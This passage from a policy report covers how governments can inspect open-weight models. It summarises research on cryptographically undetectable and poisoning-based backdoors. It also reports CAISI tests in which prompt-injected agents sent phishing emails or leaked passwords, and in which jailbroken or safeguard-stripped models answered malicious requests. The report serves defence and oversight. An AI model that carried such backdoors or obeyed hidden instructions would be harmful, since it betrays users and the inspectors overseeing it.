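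There is also a theoretical limit on what any scanner can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the model on its own data and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, and they prove that such backdoors exist in two settings.

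One backdoor construction works for any model of this kind and uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. The firm adds a check to the model that tests for a valid signature hidden in the details of the application. Without the key, the bank can't find any application on which the altered and original models disagree, however many it tries. Even after seeing examples of applications that trigger the backdoor, it can't forge a new one. The backdoor can also survive further training. However, the proof that the bank can't detect the backdoor assumes it can only submit applications and see the model's outputs. An inspector with the weights might notice the extra check.

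The other construction defeats an examiner who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs at the start. To the examiner, these look like any other random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions but haven't proved them.

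This stronger result covers only two simple types of model, one based on random features and the other a small neural network with a single hidden layer. It rules out a general guarantee that access to the weights is enough to find every backdoor, but it doesn't show that a backdoor can be hidden this well in a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept some risk.

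*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result about a weaker attacker, who can only add examples with chosen labels to the training data. The backdoor works only if the model learns a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. If the model can learn it from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

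Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With an easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a key designed to be hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. No experiment produced a backdoor that worked well for the attacker but that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

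But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and these don't come with the weights. Kaneko suggests getting them from red teaming or from analysing an incident. The result would therefore be most useful after an incident, when an inspector with the chatbot's logs wanted to know what else would trigger the same behaviour. It also doesn't apply to a developer who tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the weights. The two papers are compatible because they assume different attackers.

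An inspector could therefore honestly report which scans they ran and that the scans found nothing, but couldn't certify that the model has no backdoor. The ministry can still limit the damage that someone holding the key could do, for example by having the chatbot answer only general questions and giving it no access to citizens' files and no power to approve claims.

### Checking the files

Inspectors can be much more certain about the files themselves. The digital fingerprint that the ministry could ask an integrator to supply is a cryptographic hash. If the developer publishes a hash for each file, the ministry can calculate the hashes of its own copies and compare them in minutes. The comparison proves little if an attacker has replaced both the model and the hashes on the download page.

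A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the hashes with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As long as the ministry has the right public key, it knows that the files came from the developer and that nobody has altered them since. BSA is largely asking for this when it requests a way to verify that nobody has tampered with a model. But a signature shows only where a model came from, and a developer can also sign a model that is bad or has a backdoor.

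The file format matters for security too. Files in some older formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when the file loads, so a malicious download could attack the ministry's server before anyone used the chatbot. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the weights and a description of them. Some models also come with their own code, which a security reviewer can check in the usual way. An OSPO could do these checks with a little technical help.

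A component list for a model, similar to a software bill of materials (SBOM), would name the original model, any data sets used for further training, the necessary software and the licences, and give a hash for each file. Two common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe models and data sets. Such lists would show which chatbots run a faulty model under another name. An inspector can confirm the hashes but mostly has to rely on the developer's account of the training data.

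### What the weights leave out

An inspector can't reconstruct a model's training data from its weights, but can sometimes get the model to repeat a passage from that data, which is good evidence that the passage was there. If the model doesn't repeat a passage, the inspector has learned almost nothing about whether it was included. To learn more about the data, the ministry needs the developer's records.

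An inspector also can't tell from the weights which safety tests the developer ran, which ones the model failed, or whether anybody objected to the release. Published reports only partly fill this gap. White and colleagues say that many give little information about how the training data was treated or how the model was later adjusted, and that outsiders often can't reproduce the evaluation results. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss how a developer could prove that it trained the model correctly, which could rule out some backdoors without anyone detecting them. But the developer would also need to prove that the random numbers used in training were genuine, and would have to cooperate from the start, so nobody can add such a proof to a model that is already on the internet.

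The chatbot's answers also depend on its instructions, its documents and any filter that blocks certain questions or answers. A good model will give wrong answers if its documents still include last year's rent limits, and a filter can stop a model's bad answers before they reach citizens. As Casper and colleagues note, anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn such filters off, so an inspector would have to check that the filter is running on the ministry's server, not just that the developer supplied one.

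The 300 questions should therefore go to the complete chatbot. The hash check, the backdoor scans and the tampering tests apply to the model, so the tax office could use their results if it ran the same files.

### Thousands of modified copies

Agencies often won't run the same files, because people constantly make new versions of popular models. The Hugging Face platform hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Many models on such platforms are variants of a fairly small number of original releases, and some are made specifically to lack safeguards. Casper counted about 7,000 models of this kind on Hugging Face. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

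*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that an open-weight model that passes its tests can give rise to many derivatives that would have failed them, and nobody has to test those derivatives before use. The provider of a closed model can detect harmful further training on its own service and withdraw access, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

An inspection office for public services only has to examine the versions of a model that agencies use, which a register would identify. This answers, for public services, some people's objection that there is little point in testing the original because criminals will use a different version. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the objection on the grounds that people can get around the safety features of closed models too. That shows the problem isn't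 unique to open weights, but it doesn't make a test of the original any more informative about the copies.

How much to repeat depends on what has changed. NTIA lists several common kinds of modification. The right-hand column of this table is our own suggestion.

| Version that an agency runs | What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nothing, and the hashes match | Only the agency's complete system |
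| Quantised (weights stored less precisely to save memory) | All or most weights, slightly | A sample of the behavioural and safety tests |
| Pruned (some weights removed) | The model's structure, and possibly its abilities | Most of the tests |
| Fine-tuned (trained further on new data) | Behaviour, including possibly the safeguards | All the behavioural and safety tests, compared with the original |
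| Merged from several models | Potentially everything | Everything, as for a new model |

The documentation often doesn't help an inspector decide. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for people who publish modified models. They would state whether they repeated the safety evaluation after each kind of change, compared the results with the original model's, and used people or another AI model to judge the answers. A ministry could ask its contractor to complete it, though an auditor would still want to see the test results.

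Long chains of modification also make it harder to establish who is responsible. Casper and colleagues warn that one participant can introduce a backdoor, and that participants may work in different countries. If the housing ministry downloads a quantised version from a stranger because it fits on a cheaper server, the developer's signature no longer covers the files. It would be safer for the ministry to download the original, check the signature and have its own staff quantise it.

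Agencies can also avoid creating new versions. If the housing ministry gives its chatbot the benefit regulations as documents to consult, instead of training the model on them, the weights stay the same. The ministry can then update those documents without repeating the model tests, and the tax office's findings about the same model still apply. If forty agencies each fine-tuned their own copy, the inspection office would have forty models to examine.

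## What do model licences and the EU AI Act let a public inspector do and see?

Examining forty models would mean copying them, training some of the copies further and perhaps sending one to a test institute. An inspector may need the developer's permission for each step, which comes from the model's licence. The licence also affects how much the developer has to tell regulators, because the EU's AI Act exempts the developers of some open source models from part of its paperwork.

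### How an OSPO handles software licences

An OSPO can handle thousands of programs because most of them use one of a few standard licences. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and share a program as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence and a duty to mark changed files. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is stricter and requires anyone who passes on a changed version to offer its source code under the same licence. Once a lawyer has read these licences, the office can put them on an approved list, like the one ZenDiS keeps in Germany, with a note on what each requires.

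The office also has to check that the licences are compatible when a program combines code from several sources. For example, code under Apache 2.0 can go into a program under version 3 of the GPL, but not into one licensed only under version 2. Lawyers worked out most of these combinations long ago, so an OSPO can usually look up the answer.

A similar list could work for models because usage is concentrated. About 200 models account for nearly half of all Hugging Face downloads, according to the platform's data in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A lawyer could read their licences in a few weeks. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, already includes the use policy for Meta's Llama 4 models, so a scanner could recognise the policy, but a person would still have to decide whether a particular chatbot complies with it.

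Licence labels on models are less reliable than those on well-run software projects. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million models by the software analyst firm RedMonk, found no licence on almost 70% of them. It also describes models labelled with an Apache licence whose makers trained them using Llama and had no right to offer those terms. Some Kimi and Mistral releases use a "Modified MIT License", which in RedMonk's view is neither MIT nor open source. An OSPO that approved every licence with "MIT" in its name would accept these too. An inspector should therefore trace a modified model back to the original and read both licences.

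### What each type of licence permits

*Open Source AI Discovery*, a project in collaboration with the Open Source Initiative, collected the licences of 2,028 models from large developers in 2025 and found that about 61% used MIT or Apache 2.0. However, developers tended to use their own, more restrictive licences for their largest models and standard licences for smaller or older ones. They can choose new terms for each release, so a list of approved models would have to name exact versions.

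| Licence | Run the model | Modify it for tests | Share the modified copy | Publish results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, many Qwen, Mistral and Microsoft models) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the licence and notices | Yes |
| Company licence with use restrictions (Llama, Grok 2, some Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models) | Yes, for permitted uses | Usually, but removing safeguards may break the terms | Depends on the licence, and the recipient usually has to accept the same terms | Yes, with care over harmful outputs |
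| Non-commercial or research-only | Yes for a public body's own research, unclear for a paid contractor | Usually | Only for the permitted purposes, if at all | Usually |
| No licence | No clear permission | No clear permission | No clear permission | Probably |

Under a standard licence, the inspector has almost complete freedom. They could strip the safeguards from gpt-oss in a tampering test and legally publish the result online. A public office would have good reasons, unrelated to the licence, not to publish it.

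Some company licences set user limits that will never affect a ministry. Alibaba's licence for some Qwen models requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Meta's sets the limit at 700 million. Restrictions on use matter more. One DeepSeek licence forbids military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, so the housing ministry could use such a model to answer questions about benefits but not to reject claims without a human decision.

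These restrictions are a problem for inspectors, whose job is partly to make a model do what its licence forbids. The DeepSeek licence bars users from generating "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", which is what red teamers try to generate. Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids intentionally removing safety measures, which is the purpose of some tampering tests. xAI permits research with Grok 2 but requires commercial users to respect its guardrails, so a university might be free to run a test that a paid contractor is not. The developers presumably wrote these terms with criminals in mind, but a cautious lawyer would still want an exception for testing.

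Licence terms can restrict even a harmless test. Meta explains in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 restrict using any part of the models, including their answers, to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise". Read literally, this could cover a linear probe, because the examiner trains it on the model's activations. From Llama 3.1 onward, Meta allows such training with attribution. xAI's ban for Grok 2 applies only to training large or general-purpose models, so it would not cover a probe.

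Anyone who shares a modified copy of a model must usually pass on the developer's terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes a version of Llama 4 to include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and use a prescribed copyright notice. An inspector could easily comply when sending a copy to a test institute. The inspector often won't need to send one, because the institute can download the original and repeat the modification from the inspector's instructions.

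The company terms quoted in *Open Source AI Discovery* don't forbid publishing test results, unlike some proprietary software licences, which forbid publishing benchmarks. Publishing the outputs themselves needs more care, because printing personal details that a DeepSeek model produced during a test could breach both the licence and data protection law. The inspector should also check whether the developer can revoke the licence. DeepSeek's licence is irrevocable, but xAI can revoke its licence for Grok 2, which is awkward for an office that may have to repeat a test after publishing an unflattering report.

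Non-commercial licences are rarer. *Open Source AI Discovery* also examined 20,069 models with "open" in their name or description, and 222 of them used the common Creative Commons non-commercial licence. A public office that tests a model for free is probably acting non-commercially, but a security firm it pays may not be. Under a research-only licence, the inspector might be allowed to test a model that the ministry isn't allowed to put on its website.

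### The Llama 4 exclusion

In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release a multimodal Llama model, one that handles images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not grant the rights in multimodal models to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. End users of a product that contains such a model are exempt.

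The main Llama 4 models are all multimodal. A ministry that used one only for text would still fall under the exclusion, which depends on the model, not on how people use it. Llama 3.3 has the same clause, but when the user ptrdvn asked about it in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta replied that the 70-billion-parameter version was text only, so the clause shouldn't apply to that version.

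A ministry is not an individual, and in ordinary language it isn't a company either. Meta's FAQ supports this reading, since it describes the clause as restricting only the rights of "EU based companies and individuals". The outcome would depend on the examiner's legal form:

| Who examines or uses Llama 4 | Position under Meta's terms |
|---|---|
| A ministry or an agency that is part of the state | Probably not excluded |
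| A state-owned company, such as Germany's ZenDiS | Probably excluded |
| A security firm based in Munich | Excluded |
| An American firm that uses its own staff in the EU | Allowed, according to the FAQ |
| A ministry using a chatbot that a foreign firm built | Allowed as an end user, but perhaps not to extract and retrain the model |

These results make little practical sense. France's free software unit could probably examine Llama 4 because it sits inside a government directorate, while ZenDiS probably could not because it is legally a limited company. A German ministry could hire a Boston firm to run the tests, but not the Munich firm that has reviewed open source code for BSI. Under the FAQ, even a foreign subsidiary of an EU company may use the models if its EU parent takes no part in development or distribution.

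The FAQ suggests that the ministry is not excluded just because the civil servant who accepts the terms lives in the EU. It lets EU residents who work for a foreign company use the models at work, because the licence extends to their employer. By the same reasoning, the ministry's rights would cover a civil servant's use of the models at work, but not at home.

Meta invites government agencies to write to it if their intended use is prohibited or unclear, and decides case by case. Asking would remove the doubt, but an inspector who needs the developer's permission loses one of the main advantages of open weights. If Meta refused, the ministry would also be worse off than if it had relied on the licence text.

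ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to the terms, reports that in July 2026 Meta dropped the EU ban for its API, through which customers use models on Meta's servers. The FAQ still lists the restriction for downloaded multimodal models from Llama 3.2 to Llama 4. API access would let an inspector question the models but not examine their weights.

### Whether the terms are enforceable

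A developer can only license a right it owns, and it is unclear whether anyone owns copyright in weights. EU copyright protects an author's own intellectual creation. A programmer makes creative choices when writing code, but an automatic process sets the weights. A developer could argue that its choices of data, architecture and training were creative, but it would have to show that those choices are visible in the weights.

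White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework treats weights as data. It holds that an open source licence covers the code that defines a model's architecture but not its weights, which an open-data licence would fit better. Classing weights as data doesn't settle who owns them. The EU gives a special right to people who invest in building databases, but this right may not cover weights. The EU's top court has held that the investment must go into collecting or checking data, not creating it. A database must also consist of separate items that are useful on their own, and a single weight isn't useful by itself.

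Model weights may or may not have legal protection, so a public inspector has to plan for both possibilities. If they have none, it makes little difference whether a model has an MIT licence or no licence. In that case, Meta's restrictions would bind only people who accepted them as a contract, and an inspector who received the files from a ministry might never have done so. If weights are protected, copying any of the roughly two million unlicensed models on Hugging Face could infringe someone's rights.

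The developer's licence also can't grant rights that belong to other people. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics that its models had memorised. If memorised texts count as copies, anyone who downloads a model may be copying them, whatever its licence permits.

The EU's software directive lets anyone with the right to use a program observe, study and test how it works, even if a contract forbids it. If the directive applies to weights, an inspector could prompt the model and record its activations whatever the licence says. The right to test doesn't include a right to alter the program, so it probably wouldn't cover training a copy further.

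Testers of open-weight models are safer in some respects than testers of closed ones because they work on their own machines. They don't need to break into anyone's system, and the developer can't suspend their account. A developer would also look bad if it sued a public office for a safety test. A small contractor may not want to rely on that, and could reasonably ask the government to cover its legal costs. A law could remove most of the uncertainty by allowing a designated inspector to copy and modify any model that a public body uses.

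### Definitions of openness

A licence covers what people may do with a model, while definitions of openness also cover what the developer must publish. The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative released in October 2024, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the developer to provide the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself.

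The Model Openness Framework distinguishes completeness, which concerns the parts of a model that the developer releases, from openness, which concerns the licences on those parts. The word "open" is often used for both. Under the framework, the language model GPT-J is open because it has an Apache licence, whereas BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, is only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it. The framework sorts models into three classes by completeness.

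| Standard | Restrictions on use | Code | Training data | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | None | For training and running | Detailed information | Not required |
| Model Openness Framework, lowest class | None | Model architecture | A summary description | Required |
| Model Openness Framework, highest class | None | All of it | The data itself | Required |
| AI Act exemption | Proportionate safety limits only | Information on the architecture | A public summary, which non-exempt developers also owe | Not required |

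All four require the weights. For the housing chatbot, the framework's lowest class might be more useful to an inspector than its name suggests, because it includes test results. The Open Source AI Definition would be better for checking whether the model was trained on outdated benefit guidance.

Some free software advocates think the Open Source AI Definition asks for too little, because nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The definition's defenders answer that some data, such as medical records, can't legally be published, so a stricter rule would exclude whole fields. RedMonk thinks nobody should apply the term "open source" to AI at all. The definition may change. In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings about its future.

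How many models qualify as open source depends almost entirely on the standard used. RedMonk found that about a fifth of all the models it scanned, and more than two thirds of those with a licence, had one that the Open Source Initiative approves for software. In the larger *Open Source AI Discovery* sample, 28% had an MIT or Apache licence and 58% had an unknown one. Yet none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined provided the data information that the Open Source AI Definition requires. An office could therefore find many models that it may legally test, but very few that disclose enough for it to check their origins.

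### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act imposes duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and Article 53(2) lifts some of them for free and open source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rough test, it treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

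| Duty of the developer | Licence does not qualify | Licence qualifies | Licence qualifies, but the model has systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to those who build systems with the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
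| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Only if the model has systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require extra permission above a certain number of users, or demand a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Meta's licence and Alibaba's own Qwen licence would not qualify because they include user limits, while MIT and Apache 2.0 clearly qualify.

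It is less clear whether licences like DeepSeek's count as open source under the AI Act. The Commission accepts safety terms that restrict uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular users. DeepSeek's ban on harmful automated decisions might meet these conditions, but its ban on all military use might not. The Open Source Initiative's standards allow no such limits, so a licence can be open source under the AI Act but not under the definition that most OSPOs know.

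The developer also loses the exemption by charging indirectly, such as by making users buy support to get the model or offering it only on a website with paid advertisements. The same applies to collecting users' personal data in exchange for access, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. The developer may still sell optional services. Finally, the developer has to publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations.

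A model loses the exemption if it poses a systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. A large and capable model can stay below this threshold. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would come to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 63% of the threshold.

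Fine-tuning would almost never make the ministry the provider of a new model. The Commission's rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of benefit letters would take less than a millionth of that original computing power.

This year's reform of the act did not change the exemption. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 53. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models are unchanged. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

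Separate rules apply to complete systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act's general exception for open source systems doesn't remove the transparency duties in Article 50, so citizens would still have to be told that they are talking to a machine. If the ministry used the model to assess claims, the system would probably be high-risk. The firm that supplied the model and the provider of the system would then have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with no exception for open source general-purpose models. But it is doubtful whether a developer that only posts its weights online "supplies" them to anyone. Cooley gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, so the ministry may have to wait until then.

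### Why a more open licence can mean fewer documents

Suppose two developers release equally good models that fall below the systemic-risk threshold. One uses Apache 2.0, and the other uses a licence that requires companies with over 700 million users to ask for permission. The housing ministry could use either model for its chatbot because it will never have 700 million users. But only the second developer has to record how it trained and tested its model and give that record to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

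If the ministry builds the chatbot itself, it is a provider of an AI system, so the second developer must give it documentation about the model, but the first developer doesn't have to give it anything beyond what is already public. If the first developer is in China, as many are, it also doesn't need a representative in the EU whom a regulator could contact.

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the act's Recital 102. Open models can support research, innovation and economic growth, and they already count as highly transparent under the act. The first reason is fairly strong, because a university group might not release a model if it also had to maintain a file for regulators.

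The second reason is weaker. The Commission concedes that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or about compliance with copyright, so it keeps two duties in place. Publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about the developer's tests either, because the published account of its limitations may leave out the tests it failed.

A better defence of the exemption is that Europe has limited influence over developers who give models away. Meta has already excluded EU users because it disliked the regulatory outlook, and a developer with no European customers has even less to lose by doing so. If stricter duties led developers to withhold their models, inspectors would have neither the documents nor a clear right to examine the weights.

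The CNLL's proposal to write the Open Source AI Definition into EU law would remove much of the paradox, because developers would then have to publish their training code and detailed information on their data to earn the exemption. But developers who can't or won't meet the higher standard might have less reason to choose Apache 2.0 over a restrictive licence of their own. A narrower change would keep the present exemption only for developers who publish their test results, which most serious developers have anyway. Until the law changes, the ministry can ask an exempt developer for its results while a refusal can still affect whether it chooses the model.

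## Who evaluates open-weight models for governments now?

A developer may refuse to share its test results, and RAND's study suggests that many have few to share. The housing ministry would then need results from somebody else. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test AI models, with specialists and computing power that OSPOs lack. But these bodies mostly test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Their published results would help the ministry choose a model, but wouldn't show whether its chatbot answers questions about housing benefit correctly.

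### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the most detailed government evaluations of open-weight models. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's institute for measurement and standards. It began as NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned into CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an executive order of 29 September. That order also led NASA to revise its website, according to a notice on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The evaluations described here all appeared under the name CAISI.

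CAISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it has no power to make any developer cooperate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its other tasks. These include assessing the models of "adversary" countries and looking for backdoors in them, and CAISI also has to promote American industry by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

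CAISI's lack of legal powers hardly matters for testing open-weight models, because it downloads the weights from Hugging Face and runs them on rented cloud servers. But it can't make developers explain anything, and its reports draw only on its own tests and what developers have published.

In 2024, Congress set aside no more than $10 million for the centre's predecessor, and that money had to cover research and standards as well as testing. NIST can set salaries in broad bands instead of the usual federal grades, but a legal cap still keeps them well below what AI companies pay.

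One of CAISI's agreements resembles the work of an OSPO. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, under which CAISI helps evaluate models when the government buys them for USAi, a shared platform for federal agencies. The agreement combines GSA's knowledge of what agencies need with CAISI's expertise in testing models.

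### What CAISI found in Chinese models

All of CAISI's published reports on particular open-weight models concern Chinese ones. The reports include American open-weight models only for comparison and don't include European ones such as Mistral's.

| Model and date of report | Main comparison models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, covering abilities, security and censorship | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
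| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, earlier DeepSeek models | 8 ability benchmarks, and censorship in four languages | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 ability benchmarks, and cost | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 ability benchmarks, hijacking and safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
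| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | One benchmark and one simulated network, both on cyberattacks | Better than GLM-5.2, far below the leading US models |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Not covered here | Cyber abilities | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had the most alarming results. It describes a test in which attackers hid instructions in material given to agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading US models, and some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords in the simulation. When the testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests,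 compared with 8% for the US models. A hijacker could do little with a chatbot that only answers questions, but the hijacking result would matter a great deal if the ministry later let its chatbot open citizens' letters and send replies.

A model's test results can depend heavily on the language of the test. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, politically sensitive questions, its answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but 7% in English, and less often still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI didn't test German, Italian or Danish, and the rates in those languages could be different again.

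The most complete account of CAISI's methods is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from a Beijing company. CAISI first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, then ran the ability benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came close to the best US models in science and mathematics, scoring 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. It was much weaker at long practical tasks. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

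The security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that continually generates new attacks tailored to a particular model, and GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without stating a malicious purpose.

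CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed. It acknowledges that people can remove them and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse. It also reported no probes of the model's internal activations and no search for backdoors, although backdoors are in its mandate. CAISI used the weights mainly to run the model privately. It may do more than it publishes, but this is the best-documented government evaluation of an open-weight model, and the public evidence from it is almost entirely about behaviour.

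CAISI works quickly. It published its GLM-5.2 report about three weeks after the model's release and its Kimi K2 Thinking results five weeks after that model's release. Most government-funded software audits took longer than that just to arrange.

### How CAISI measures a model's lag

Several of these reports compare a model with the US frontier in months. To get there, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of exam results. In CAISI's version, model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The probability that the model solves the task is

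p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10<sup>460/400</sup>). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI then plotted the scores against release dates to see when US models reached the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier.

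A single score makes progress easy to track but hides differences that matter to a buyer. V4 Pro was only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the science questions but 34 points behind on PortBench. A ministry that wants to automate its programming should consider the PortBench gap, though one that wants a model to answer questions from documents might reasonably ignore it.

### Objections to the evaluations

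The choice of benchmarks can change the result considerably. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as US models released two months earlier, while CAISI's figure was eight months. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't pick them for their results. It also included two benchmarks whose questions aren't public, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's figure, but its set of benchmarks has changed between reports. The GLM-5.2 results leave out the abstract reasoning test used in the V4 Pro report and add a test of how well models can build attacks. CAISI could more convincingly answer the suspicion that it picks benchmarks for their results if it published a dated list of them before each evaluation.

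Outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions are secret. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, and when it released the V4 Pro results, it had promised a detailed description but not yet published one. A public auditor would also have to decide whether to publish its questions. Developers could train on published questions about housing benefit, but if the auditor kept them secret, a developer with a bad score could reasonably ask to see what went wrong. As a compromise, the auditor could publish a sample and let a second examiner check the rest in confidence.

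Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also says its scores on a popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. These choices skew comparisons if they suit some models better than others.

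In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' filters and the open-weight models without any. It did so because people would receive the models this way, which seems right for an agency that downloads a model and uses it as is. A ministry that added its own filter could get a better result than the reports suggest.

The most serious objection is that the US government has an interest in the outcome. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan that required it to study Chinese models. It tested for political bias by checking for one foreign government's narratives, and a European ministry may also want to check for American ones. The results on abilities could still be accurate, because a government can choose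 questions that suit it and mark the answers honestly.

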